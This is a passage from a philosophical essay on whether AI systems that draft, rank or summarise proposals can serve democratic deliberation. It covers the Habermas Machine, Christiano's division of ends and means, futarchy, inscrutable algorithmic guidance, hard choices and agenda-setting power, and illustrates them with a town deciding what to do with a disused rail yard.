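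Lafont has another argument, which does not depend on prediction. It comes from her exchange with the political theorist Robert Goodin, who holds that people are not deferring blindly if they use their own judgement to decide whom to defer to. In one of his cases, a citizen accepts majority decisions because Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed that, under certain conditions, no other voting rule lets her get her way more often. If three voters each have an even and independent chance of favouring any proposal, a voter under majority rule loses only when both of the others disagree with her, so she gets her way 75 per cent of the time. She would get it 62.5 per cent of the time if every change needed unanimity, and 50 per cent if one of the others decided alone. Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly, since she picked the rule because it tends to give her what she wants.

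Goodin and Lafont disagree about a citizen who accepts majority decisions because she thinks majorities are usually right. Goodin says she still governs herself, since she and her fellow citizens chose the rule and supply the votes. Lafont replies that a correct decision might go against everything this citizen values. Even if she values correctness most, Lafont says, she can obey a decision without knowing the reasons for it but cannot make it her own. A majority might permit gene editing of embryos because it is harmless, or because the benefits outweigh the risks, and each reason would commit her to different views on other questions.

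Goodin is right that nobody can think through every public question and that choosing whom to trust takes judgement. But Lafont's point about reasons matters a great deal to a group that is settling its goals, because a goal is supposed to guide later choices. Suppose the residents learn only that flats are the right answer, and next year the council asks about its two car parks. If flats were right because young families are leaving, the car parks should probably become housing too. If flats were right because the yard is beside the station, the earlier answer is little help. This objection applies more to a ranking without reasons than to a group statement, which at least gives reasons that members can compare with their own.

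Lafont makes the same complaint about citizens' assemblies with the power to decide, so it is not specific to AI. People outside an assembly have no more reason to think that its majority shares their values than that its minority does. If voters with no view followed the assembly's recommendation in a referendum, they might raise support from 65 to 80 per cent and make a contested policy look settled. She would object if the council treated the sixty residents' vote as final, whether or not they had used AI.

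Other theorists have since added government by algorithm to the list of shortcuts. Their standard example is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, in which an automated system sent welfare recipients notices of debts that many did not owe. The government agreed in 2020 to pay A$1.2 billion to settle a class action. Official inquiries found that recipients had no clear way to understand and challenge the scheme's figures and had no part in its design. European data protection law offers a partial remedy by letting people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to step in. But individuals can use this right only after a decision, and it gives citizens no say in which decisions to automate or what the system should aim at. Under such a rule, the youth worker could ask the council to check her proposal's score, but not to explain why predicted support was the measure. Because an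 AI mediator issues proposals rather than decisions, the comparison with robodebt fits a ranked list only where officials routinely adopt the top option.

### What the Habermas Machine leaves people to do

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) offers the most detailed criticism of a single system. It examines the Habermas Machine as its designers have described it, and its main objections are that the system overvalues agreement, confines people to writing and voting in private, and breaks deliberation into separate tasks.

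He says the machine counts as working only if it produces a common statement, so a group can't finish by discovering that its members want incompatible things. He also thinks the designers misread Habermas, whom they named it after. Habermas held that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, but he called actual consensus "unattainable" and wanted every outcome to stay open to challenge. Wichers similarly holds in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that democracy was never meant to resolve people's disagreements.

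None of the five conditions for collaborative deliberation forbids a group to look for agreement. The charge applies mainly to the right to reject options, because in the last step members choose between two statements and cannot choose to have none. Designers could easily add that choice. Palomo Hernández goes too far when he adds that the machine presents its output as closed to further debate. Tessler and colleagues describe a process that could include more rounds of critique, and they accepted in their original paper that people may still hold different views at the end.

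A subtler problem is that making a goal more specific risks losing some people's agreement. Those who want flats and those who want a park could both accept "The yard should serve the whole community", but it would leave the goal as vague as before. A system that searches for the most widely endorsed text may therefore do best by staying general, and Lazar and Manuali suspect that some AI-written consensus statements are just vague enough to hide a disagreement. Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer than those of human mediators, which is some evidence against this, at least for groups of five.

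The objection about privacy is stronger. Nobody using the machine has to defend an opinion against a neighbour's question, so it largely fails the condition that members answer one another's reasons. Palomo Hernández concludes that participants who change their minds cannot have done so because they exchanged arguments. That is a little unfair, because a group statement passes on other people's arguments, and someone who reads in it that young families are leaving may change her mind for that reason. But she can't ask the person who made that point how many families have left, or mention the car parks and hear a reply.

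People may lose other things by not meeting. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, points out in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the researchers measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another. He thinks democracy depends heavily on disagreements and emotional reactions between people. The experiments included no face-to-face discussion, so they did not test this view.

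Tessler and colleagues reply, in effect, that their tool was not meant to do everything, and they leave live discussion to human moderators, other software or some wider process. The sixty residents could talk on Saturday, have the machine draft a statement overnight and argue over it on Sunday. The privacy objection would not apply to that arrangement, because it applies only when the machine replaces the meeting. Any council that compares fifteen minutes per question with three weekends will be tempted to replace the meeting.

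*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on Habermas's theory to give a reason to doubt that a machine could supply the missing half of the conversation by questioning people and arguing back. A chatbot adapts to what a person says, but it does not reflect on its own norms and change course as a result, so it does not qualify as a proper partner in argument. Put more plainly, it has no stake in the decision. When the youth worker's neighbours lose an argument to her, they have to give up something they wanted from the yard, but a chatbot can concede every point without giving up anything.

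Palomo Hernández bases his charge about separate tasks on the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli's theory that automation copies the division of labour. Designers cut a process into pieces so that each becomes cheap. He says that people who only write and rank become political "patients" instead of agents, and that their work becomes input for the machine.

Dividing up the work is not a loss in itself. Citizens' assemblies have staff who write up proposals, and Cohen's model of deliberation also has separate stages. Whether something is lost depends on which tasks leave the group. Machine drafting does little harm if members can redraft, but the simulated election discards most drafts before members see any, which weakens the link between the outcome and their own reasons. It also limits their right to add options, since a draft built on the youth worker's idea could be discarded before anyone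 had read it.

Palomo Hernández's criticism is weakest on equal standing. He describes the designers' idea of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction, but he bases this on the 2022 predecessor, and the later machine counts rankings instead. Tessler and colleagues add that designers can change the counting rule, for example to amplify minority voices. These points answer the charge of utilitarianism, but how much extra weight a minority deserves is still a question about goals. In the experiments, the designers decided that question and also controlled the questions put to participants, although Palomo Hernández accepts that writing questions is not strictly part of the tool. He also grants that many of the same faults occur in other kinds of organised deliberation.

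### What automation takes away

Lazar and Manuali ask about language models in general, and they start from six values of democracy. Three are good in themselves: democracy treats citizens as equals, authorises those who govern and holds them to account, and gives people the chance to exercise civic virtue by taking part. Democracy also reconciles people with competing interests, lets them change their preferences by dealing with one another, and pools what they know.

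Some of these goods exist only if people do the deliberating themselves. An AI delegate that voted exactly as its owner would have might represent her better than most politicians do, but she would not have taken part or met the opponents who might have changed her mind. Lazar and Manuali think it is valuable in its own right to see a question from another person's side and to change one's view because of that encounter. If they are right, better predictions cannot make up for this loss in proposals such as *Habermolt*, which would have AI representatives deliberate for people who lack the time.

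Their argument about decisions runs as follows:

1. Citizens have conflicting interests and values, so every decision leaves some of them on the losing side.
2. Losers have good reason to accept defeat when they can see that the procedure was fair.
3. They can see this only if the procedure is simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge.
4. A majority vote meets these standards. A language model does not, because nobody can inspect how it got from people's opinions to its answer, a second run may give a different answer, and someone with a stake in the result could try to manipulate it.
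5. Language models should therefore stay out of the formal procedures that settle such conflicts.

The Habermas Machine only partly fits this description. Anyone can check its vote count by hand, but a language model fills in the ballots for the simulated election. A resident could verify that the homes draft beat the hall draft by five votes to four without knowing why the model marked her ballot for the homes draft. The argument therefore applies to choosing the shortlist, and much less to the vote that follows.

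Lazar and Manuali object less to summaries, because officials cannot read everything the public sends them and a faithful summary would serve all six values. Their evidence that summaries can be unfaithful comes from early models. For example, when researchers used language models to analyse public comments to a US government agency in 2023, the models often changed the meaning in small but significant ways. Their doubts about accountability and measurement apply to newer models too. One model can repeat the same mistake in every consultation, whereas different human summarisers make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Nobody can hold the model to account, either. Some standard tests also score a summary by the words it shares with a reference text, so deleting a "not" can reverse the meaning and barely affect the score.

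They also doubt two of the supporters' main hopes. Supporters hope that new options written by AI will help resolve disputes. "Democratic politics is probably not being held back by a lack of imagination," they write, and in a real conflict people judge a compromise by whose interests it serves. This seems truer of national politics than of a rail yard, where six proposals missed an option that one resident could describe in a sentence. Supporters also hope that cheap AI facilitation will open deliberation to many more people. They think the main obstacle is that too few citizens are willing to give up their time, and that people reach compromises more readily when they meet in person.

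Lazar and Manuali see more promise for language models in the informal public sphere, outside official decisions. The models could reorder social media feeds so that they reward outrage less, translate, put official language into plain words, and help people get advice they could not find on a government website. Lazar and Manuali even welcome some AI-supported forums, as long as these are not presented as a way to settle disputes.

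They admit that no clear line separates the informal sphere from the formal one, and a ranked list of proposals is hard to place in either. The list seems permissible because it decides nothing, yet a council that receives six proposals will rarely choose a seventh. Revel and Pénigaud want AI summaries to guide decisions without binding them. They argue that a group has no single, pre-existing will to measure, because what people want depends partly on how they are asked. They also warn that officials could use such a summary to justify a decision they had already made, as a council might if it had always wanted to build flats.

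### Organised interests and lasting conflict

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue that people exert power together, through parties, unions and social movements, and that tools that consult citizens individually leave these organisations out. They reject the view, mostly shared by both sides so far, that politics consists of individuals with opinions who need a good way to combine them. They call the Habermas Machine "deliberation without citizens".

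Suppose 150 members of a tenants' union live near the rail yard. At a public meeting, their spokesman can say that the union will campaign against any councillor who votes for expensive flats, and offer to drop the campaign if a third of the flats have low rents. If the members send in separate comments instead, the AI system will report strong concern about rents. That report may be accurate, but it gives the union no way to offer councillors a deal or commit to one.

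Some political scientists add that lasting relationships, unlike a single discussion, give opponents a reason to compromise, because they expect to meet again, and give losers a reason to accept defeat, because they might win next time. ISAIAH, a coalition of religious and community groups in Minnesota, faced a split in 2022 when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The ruling appalled its progressive Christians, while its Muslim groups, its Black barbershops and parts of its rural membership supported it. The coalition's organisers were used to meeting for four hours every other Monday to work out their shared goals. After difficult talks the groups stayed united, and in 2023 they helped win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a majority of one.

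The reform of kidney allocation, which Tessler and colleagues cite to show how slow consultation is, supports the same reading. Doctors, patients and donor families with different ideas of fairness had to keep dealing with one another, and over the years they developed enough common purpose to accept a formula that did not please everyone. An AI system might have written the same formula in an afternoon, but it is hard to say whether the people it disadvantaged would have accepted it. But the delay also left patients for years under a rule that many people thought unfair.

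Oleart and Palomo Hernández direct much of this objection at citizens' assemblies themselves, with or without AI, because people drawn by lot answer to no organisation. AI mediation also doesn't have to work against organisations. The tenants' union could use a Habermas Machine to agree on its own demands before meeting the council.

The two critics also observed the European Citizens' Panels, in which randomly chosen people advise the European Commission. At a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, the organisers gave participants goggles and avatars for an online session. This made it harder for older and less technically confident people to take part, and the session ran almost entirely as an ordinary video call, with little discussion. At a panel on studying and training abroad, organisers used DALL-E, an image generator, to give faces to imaginary people the policy was meant to help. Several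 of these imaginary people were women of colour, a group mostly missing from the panel.

These episodes are embarrassing but weak evidence about AI mediation, since neither the goggles nor the portraits mediated anything. The staff's work is more relevant, because it shows that people can also give a group a list it did not write. Facilitators summarised and sorted the discussions in a large database, and the organisers' team merged the groups' proposals into the final set that the panel voted on. Experts also narrow discussion. In 2019 the organisers of two British citizens' juries asked how to trade off an AI system's performance against explanations of its decisions, which left little room to ask whether public bodies should use such systems at all. Oleart and Palomo Hernández accept that facilitators and translators can bias a panel. They deny that AI would solve this, because it has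 biases of its own and no political decision can satisfy every interest.

AI mediation can displace shared reasoning only where people already reason together. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota warns of a future like Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", in which four vast computers silently steer the world's economy. But Sorota also observes that politics already runs on a "paradigm of deference", in which people vote every few years and officials make the day-to-day decisions. This is a good reply to the critics in the case of the two thousand commenters, because without AI a busy official would have skimmed their comments and none of them would have answered another. The sixty residents do have shared reasoning to lose. If the organisers decide that the ranked list leaves little to discuss, they may cut the three weekends of argument to one.

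### Beyond one machine

The town could rebuild its system to meet these criticisms. Residents would write the question themselves and talk face to face before and after seeing any draft. The system would report where they disagree as well as where they agree, and they could vote for none of the options. The criticisms about agreement and isolation would then be much weaker, because they concern how one particular system works.

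Discarded options would remain a problem. Any system that turns two thousand comments into six proposals leaves things out, and residents cannot respond to reasons they never see. A clerk would leave things out too, but the youth worker could ask him at a meeting why her idea was missing and dispute his answer. A language model will also give an explanation if asked, but it may not describe how the model actually made the selection. The town could publish every discarded draft, but this would help only if people read them.

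A ranking would still need a measure. If the youth worker's proposal comes fourth, she cannot learn from its rank what the town has committed itself to by preferring the other three, or why she should accept the result. Better software would not supply these reasons. The residents would have to argue about what the measure should be, which would mean deliberating about the goal itself.

This concern applies much less once a group has settled its goal. Suppose the residents debate what to do with the yard and agree that it should house young families at rents they can afford. One resident who knows nothing about drainage or building costs lets an AI system rank the builders' bids. In Lafont's terms, she defers with informational blindness but not political blindness, because she has reason to expect the ranking to match what she would choose if she knew more.

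## The view that people should choose the ends and machines the means

When residents agree on a goal and then let an AI system rank the builders' bids, they are following an old and sensible arrangement. Many people who dislike the idea of a machine drafting a town's goals are content with this. It requires far less of citizens than arguing about everything, and it appears to leave the most important part to them.

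### Citizens in the driver's seat

The philosopher Thomas Christiano developed the best-known version of this division of labour in the 1990s, with experts and officials in mind. It addresses a problem that goes back to Plato. Governing takes specialised knowledge, and most people's jobs and families leave them little time to acquire it, so it is hard to see how they could rule. Christiano (2015) sums up his answer in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*. Citizens choose the aims that society is to pursue, and the rest of the political system faithfully pursues them. This puts citizens in the "driver's seat", even if they lack the expertise to carry out those aims themselves.

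People can use things well without knowing how they work. Christiano (2019) points out in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that people do no better in surveys about the food they eat and the machines they rely on than in surveys about politics. They still manage to look after their interests because they depend on doctors, mechanics and friends who know more. He applies the same thinking to policy. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017), he accepts that voters are not informed enough to choose between a free-trade and a protectionist candidate.

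The citizens' task is still harder than it sounds. In Christiano's model, they choose values and the trade-offs between them, and these choices must be definite enough to guide policy. If the residents wanted more homes and more green space, they would also have to say how much of one they would give up for the other. Their aims can include rights that officials must respect when pursuing the other aims.

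Christiano does not deny that some people may be wiser than others about what a society should aim for. He argues that modern societies disagree too much about values to have a public standard for identifying those people, so giving them extra power would officially favour some citizens' interests over others'. The same reasoning would rule out letting an AI system choose a society's aims, however good its moral judgement, because citizens would disagree about what good judgement is.

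In practice, citizens rarely write their own aims. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, observes that on Christiano's account citizens are more like consumers, because they mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civil society groups have prepared. The six proposals for the rail yard are packages of this kind.

Christiano once thought it was enough for officials to pursue the citizens' aims, whether or not citizens could tell. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that this was an unattractive picture of democracy. He now holds that citizens also need reasonable confidence that officials are pursuing their aims, and some way to respond when they lose that confidence. They can get this confidence without becoming experts. An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to politicians and journalists,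 who explain it to everyone else. Rival experts also have reasons to point out bad work.

An AI ranking weakens the first of these checks, because the chain of explanation must start with someone who understands the reasoning. The second check still works, since a councillor who distrusts the ranking can ask an engineer or another system to look at the same bids.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

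In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, the economist Robin Hanson separates ends from means more sharply than Christiano does. He thinks governments often adopt policies that knowledgeable people could have told them were harmful, but that putting those people in charge would not help because they might serve themselves. He proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that betting markets predict which policies would raise it. When market prices clearly indicate that a proposal would increase expected welfare, it would become law.

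The mechanism uses bets that organisers cancel if a condition is not met. Suppose the town council defines success as the number of families with young children living there in five years. Two markets trade a contract that pays a penny per family. Organisers cancel all trades in the first market if the town does not build flats on the yard, and all trades in the second if it does. If the contract sells for £52 in the first market and £49 in the second, traders expect 5,200 families with the flats and 4,900 without, so the town builds the flats.

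Hanson trusts markets because people who bet on a subject they don't understand lose money, and eventually stop. He cites evidence that racetrack odds beat experts' predictions, orange juice futures beat government weather forecasts, and betting markets beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. An AI system that forecast the number of families could replace the traders without changing the structure.

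He describes the scheme as neutral between ideologies. It could produce extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what traders think would achieve it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with one for aggregating information, and that he would reform only the second.

Hanson suggests starting the measure from gross domestic product and adding measures of things like health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Each addition needs a weight, and the weights will decide many policies before anyone places a bet. Representatives could also write a policy into the measure, for instance by adding a large bonus if a particular road gets built. Hanson foresaw this and suggested that courts might have to prevent it, but judges would then need to tell whether something presented as a value was really a policy.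 The economist Tyler Cowen said he would bet against futarchy because he doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily.

### Following guidance nobody can inspect

In Christiano's account, citizens can ask an expert for reasons, but an AI system that weighs thousands of factors may produce none that anyone can check. In *Inscrutable processes*, the philosopher Marinus Ferreira argues that people can follow such guidance without losing agency, and that it often lets them achieve more.

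Ferreira distinguishes knowing what counts as following an instruction from knowing the reasons for it. Someone told to close a door needs to know which door and what counts as closed, but she doesn't need to know that the room is draughty. He calls following guidance with both kinds of knowledge "knowing conformity", and following it with only the first kind "mere conformity". A child who stays away from a hot stove because her parents told her to is merely conforming, but she avoids a burn just as well as a child who understands heat.

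Ferreira's main example is a bank manager judging loan applications from small businesses with little financial history. An algorithm sorts the applicants by their resemblance to past borrowers, perhaps using details such as customer reviews that a person would struggle to weigh. If it sorts them correctly often enough, the bank makes sound loans and the businesses get their money, although nobody can explain why it classified a given applicant as it did. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour. People already take part in many such divisions, as when a patient follows medical advice she would need years of training to assess.

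Ferreira argues that people who refuse mere conformity can reach only the ends they can reason their way to by themselves, while people who accept it can reach those ends and others as well. Those who accept it will sometimes follow a bad process and fail, but he says they would have failed without it too. He concludes that people who insist on understanding everything "choose failure over success".

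The claim that they would have failed anyway seems too quick. A town that follows bad advice may have to live with the wrong buildings for decades, whereas it would still have its rail yard after waiting a year. Ferreira answers that it is just as easy to imagine cases where doing nothing turns out worse. That is true, but it gives the town no reason to choose guidance it cannot check over waiting.

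Ferreira admits that following guidance without knowing the reasons for it is second best, because people cannot then safely extend it to new cases. Some algorithms for diagnosing skin cancer learned to associate cancer with a ruler in the photograph, because rulers appear more often beside cancerous lesions. Ferreira thinks people can judge a process nobody understands only by whether it achieves the end they use it for.

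This test requires an end that people can recognise when they reach it. Ferreira says he assumes that the processes he discusses are worthwhile and their ends justifiable. That is reasonable for the bank, which wants its money back and will find out whether it gets it. A town still deciding what its rail yard is for has no such result to check.

He narrows the defence further by excluding processes meant to help their participants understand something, such as education and perhaps legal judgment. Deliberative democrats would also exclude collective decisions about ends, since they think citizens owe one another reasons. He also says that the people who build an algorithm remain answerable for its training data and the criteria they set for it. His argument therefore supports letting a machine search in ways nobody can follow, but it does not excuse anyone from explaining what they told it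 to look for.

### How choosing among means settles ends

Henry Richardson disputes the premise that Ferreira takes for granted. In *Democratic Autonomy*, he rejects purely instrumental approaches to policy, such as cost-benefit analysis. He holds that goals are vague. If so, people find out what they want partly by seeing what they would have to give up for it. They settle their ends while choosing among means, so they cannot simply leave the choice of means to machines and still choose the ends themselves.

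Suppose the residents have agreed on two aims for the yard, housing and green space, and an AI system ranks two plans. Plan A scores 9 out of 10 for housing and 3 for green space. Plan B scores 6 and 6.5. With *w* again as the weight on housing, the totals are:

- Plan A: 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*
- Plan B: 6*w* + 6.5(1 − *w*) = 6.5 − 0.5*w*

At a weight of 0.5, B wins by 6.25 to 6.0. At 0.6, A wins by 6.6 to 6.2. They tie near 0.54. Even if the residents accept both aims and every score, the ranking still contains a judgement about ends, because it depends on the weight.

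Christiano has always said that citizens must set the trade-offs, so he could reply that the residents should vote on *w* and leave the rest to the machine. But few of them could say what a weight of 0.5 commits them to. Choosing B over A means giving up 3 points of housing for 3.5 points of green space, and nobody can tell whether that is a good trade without knowing what a point is. If it means thirty fewer flats and an extra lawn the size of a football pitch, a resident can begin to judge it. She will probably want to know who would live in the flats and whether there is a park nearby. By then she is comparing the plans themselves, and any weight she gives afterwards will reflect the conclusion she reached.

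Even with equal weights, the way green space is scored can change which plan wins. Suppose the system had compared green space with the best parks in the country instead of the best in the town, halving both green scores to 1.5 and 3.25. With equal weights, A would now win by 5.25 to 4.63. Residents who had voted in advance for equal weights would have got the other plan because of a scoring decision they might never have heard of.

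Psychologists have found a similar instability in people. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) cites Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's conclusion that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. People can choose one of two things but put a higher price on the other, although both questions should reveal the same preference. Ivanković raises a related problem for Christiano. Equivalent descriptions of a choice can lead people to decide differently, so whoever words the description may influence the values citizens express. He concludes that democracies need experts in how to present choices, which would give experts a part in choosing ends, a task Christiano reserved for citizens.

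Christiano leaves room for people to change their minds. He calls his model incomplete, and expects citizens to rethink their aims once society has done what it can to achieve them and they see what that society is like. This works fairly well for a tax rate, because a government can change it the following year. But the town will build on its rail yard only once, so residents have to rethink their aims beforehand. AI can help by quickly working out what each plan would mean for rents, traffic and sunlight, which gives people something definite to react to.

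Another reply is that citizens lost this power long before AI. *Is Bureaucracy Compatible with Democracy? (2009)* discusses Richardson's own worry that officials who decide how to enact a policy have more power over specific decisions than the average citizen. A town planner who scores six proposals in a spreadsheet also has to choose weights. Handing the scoring to a machine may therefore take away nothing the residents had before. But this reply helps only if someone is accountable for the weights, and councillors can question a planner or a software firm about them only if they know the weights exist.

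### The patient's aims

Doctors call their version of this division shared decision-making. The patient knows what matters to her, the doctor knows what each treatment is likely to do, and they choose together. A teacher with cancer of the larynx, for example, might hear from her doctor that surgery offers the better chance of survival and radiotherapy the better chance of keeping her natural voice. A system that ranks treatments by survival will put surgery first. Even if its predictions are excellent, ranking this way treats a longer life as her only aim.

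The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this argument in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), a paper about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatment options for cancer patients. She warned that if a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine could return to paternalism, in which doctors decide what is good for their patients. This time the software would make that decision, perhaps without the patient or the doctor noticing. She wanted such systems to be "value-flexible", so that the ranking responds to each patient's goals and the system encourages patients and doctors to discuss them.

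The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, overlooked the chance that large amounts of data would make medicine more personal, and blurred the difference between giving advice and making a decision. McDougall answered that she had described opportunities as well as risks. Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decisions matters most for the division of labour. A ranked list is only advice, and the teacher can refuse surgery. But the ranking already depends on a choice of goal, and she can't learn that from hearing the list called advice. Jasper Debrabander and Heidi Mertes later added that both sides had concentrated on how Watson produced its results, when the way it presented them could also affect a patient's autonomy.

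Value-flexibility solves only part of the problem, because the teacher has to know her goals before she can enter them. On the day of her diagnosis, she may not know how to weigh her voice against her chance of survival. She might learn more from meeting someone who has had the operation and hearing him speak. A useful system would let her change her answers as she learned what they implied, and could show her how each change affected the ranking.

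Patients can also misjudge what their own values require. Ivanković takes an example from the philosopher Emma Bullock, in which a Muslim patient refuses an intravenous drip because he wrongly believes it would break his fast. A system that accepted his stated aim would rank his treatments badly. He needs someone who will ask what he thinks his religion forbids, and perhaps suggest that he check with an imam.

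The system's owner matters too. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano describes a frightened patient who knows little about medicine and must decide quickly. A recommender system run by a company that profits from expensive treatment might almost determine her choice. He thinks a conscientious doctor can present the options to the same patient without manipulating her, and a recommender could conceivably do so too. A value-flexible system also learns a lot about what persuades a patient, and the company could use this to sell her something.

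### Choices with no best option

All these attempts to find the right weights assume that right weights exist. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good either. She calls such options "on a par". They have different strengths but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall, as two very different careers might be.

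Goodman sets out Chang's argument that two options need not be equal just because neither is better. Suppose a resident thinks neither Plan A nor Plan B is better, and the architect then adds ten trees to Plan B. The new version is certainly better than the old one. If A and B had been equal, it would have to be better than A as well. But the resident may reasonably still be undecided between it and A, so the original plans cannot have been equal.

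A weighted score cannot represent her position. If the weight makes the two plans tie, raising B's green score from 6.5 to 6.6 puts B ahead by about 0.05, and the system will recommend it. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a single score cannot show that two options are on a par.

The resident may simply lack information, but Chang argues that a choice can be hard even for someone who has all the relevant information. Someone who has tasted both the apple pie and the lemon sorbet knows all she needs to about which she finds tastier, yet she may be unable to put either first, even after someone adds cream to the pie. Another explanation is that "better" is vague. Chang replies that people may settle a vague case arbitrarily, for instance by tossing a coin, but that this is never an acceptable way to settle a hard choice on its merits. This reply is less decisive, because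 people might refuse to toss a coin over something important simply out of worry that they have missed a reason.

Chang argues that someone facing a hard choice can commit or drift. People commit when they put themselves behind some feature of an option, which creates a new reason to choose it. A town might commit to being a place where young families can stay, and would then have a reason to consider them when deciding about its car parks. People drift when they choose an option without putting themselves behind it. A council drifts if it approves whichever plan scores 0.05 higher, even though its minutes will probably make the decision look clear.

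Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not try. His example is an employer who wants an algorithm to treat men and women fairly when it recommends job candidates. Computer scientists have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive fairness conditions generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman thinks some of the definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one before a machine can apply it. Even someone who doubts this can accept that asking only for fairness doesn't specify what the machine should do.

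Chang is more hopeful. She accepts that machines will make more and more choices for people, and proposes designing them to recognise hard choices and involve a person at that point. Goodman's objection applies to systems that reduce everything to a single score. A language model can write that neither plan is better, but it cannot commit the town to one. Even if it accurately predicts that the residents would commit themselves to housing young families, they have not yet done so.

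Groups pose a difficulty that neither philosopher resolves. Thirty of the sixty residents may think Plan A is clearly better, while the other thirty think Plan B is. No resident faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, but the town still has to decide. A vote can bind all sixty to a plan, but it cannot make the losers support it.

### When the division holds

Sometimes a machine can find an option that makes the disagreement about weights unimportant. Suppose the system searches further and finds Plan C, which puts taller flats at one end of the yard and scores 8 for housing and 7 for green space. Its total is 7 + *w*, so it beats Plan B at every weight and beats Plan A unless the weight on housing is above 0.8. Residents who disagree over whether the weight should be 0.5 or 0.6 can all support it. This is the best argument for using machines to find the means, and Richardson's objection does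 not defeat it as long as the two scores cover what the residents care about. The youth worker would object that they don't, because neither score measures anything to do with teenagers.

The division also holds when a group has agreed on a goal and can measure whether it has reached it. Once the residents have approved a design, the builders' bids differ mainly in price, finishing date and the risk of defects, and the town will eventually find out how good the system's predictions were. The American kidney formula can rank patients without a debate over each kidney because people had already argued over its trade-offs for years. They were discussing proposed rules when they did so, which means that even in this case they considered ends and means together.

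The division between ends and means fails when a measure stands in for a goal that people have not clearly defined, or when a means turns out to matter in itself. Suppose accepting the cheapest bid would close the only footpath to the primary school for two years. Nobody had listed keeping the footpath open among the town's aims, because nobody had imagined losing it. A resident who read the bid would see the problem and could ask her neighbours whether the saving was worth it. If the system shows her only the bid's rank and price, she will not find out until the footpath closes.

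## Does control of the list mean control of the outcome?

Political scientists worried about omissions like the missing footpath long before software could draft the options. In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the American scholar E. E. Schattschneider contrasted politics with a college debate, in which both sides agree beforehand on the question. Political opponents rarely do, he wrote, because "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power" (quoted on the website Quotewise). A handbook chapter, *E. E. Schattschneider*, identifies his main contribution as the concept of agenda-setting, which he called the "conflict of conflicts".

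Two years later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used a similar idea to criticize colleagues who measured power by watching who won open disputes. They argued that people also exercise power when they use a community's values, myths and procedures to keep its decisions to "safe" issues. They called this nondecision-making. Suppose a developer persuades the council to ask residents only how many flats the rail yard should have. Someone who then studied the vote would see a fair contest between people who wanted more flats and people who wanted fewer.

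*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that this idea conflates covert control by somebody with a general bias in how institutions work, and that it gives researchers little help. Both objections are relevant to AI. The youth worker's idea may be missing from the six proposals because an official told the system to favour uses that pay for themselves, or because the sorting software drops small clusters of comments without anyone having considered it. Residents see the same list either way, but the remedies differ. Software has made research easier in one respect, because it can keep every draft it rejects. Anyone with access can then count what the residents never saw, although the records won't show options that no person or machine wrote down.

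### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much influence the power to propose gives over the outcome. In their model, only one official or committee, the setter, may make a proposal, and it makes just one. Voters either accept it or fall back on the status quo.

Suppose three councillors must decide how much of the rail yard to build on. Their ideal figures are 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and each prefers whichever option is closer to her own. Old sheds cover 10 per cent of the site and will stay if the council rejects the plan. The planning officer who writes the plan wants to build on 85 per cent.

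The middle councillor, at 50, has the deciding vote. The status quo is 40 points below her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 40 points above it, or 90. The officer proposes 85 and wins by two votes to one, though the result is 35 points higher than the middle councillor wanted.

If the sheds covered 40 per cent of the site, the status quo would be only 10 points from her ideal, and the officer could get at most 60 per cent. In general, if *m* is the middle voter's ideal and *q* is a status quo below it, the highest proposal that can pass is 2*m* − *q*. Once *q* reaches 50, the officer cannot gain by making a proposal.

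Now suppose that any councillor may amend the plan, and one proposes 50 per cent. The councillors who favour 20 or 50 prefer this to any higher figure, and those who favour 50 or 80 prefer it to any lower one, so the result returns to 50, whatever the officer wanted.

The right to say no therefore protects people least when they most dislike what they already have. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, while admitting that it looks perverse, that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because voters could then say no without losing the service entirely. They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for spending above a legal limit. That limit grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to what the district had spent in 1916. If the model is right, a board's bargaining power depended partly on how little its district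 had spent that year.

A disused rail yard is a poor status quo, and residents may accept a lot to be rid of it. Having six proposals instead of one doesn't necessarily help. If the six plans would build on 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95 per cent of the site, the middle councillor, who prefers 50, will choose 70, and the councillor who prefers 20 will agree that this is the least bad. The chosen plan is then 20 points above the middle councillor's preference.

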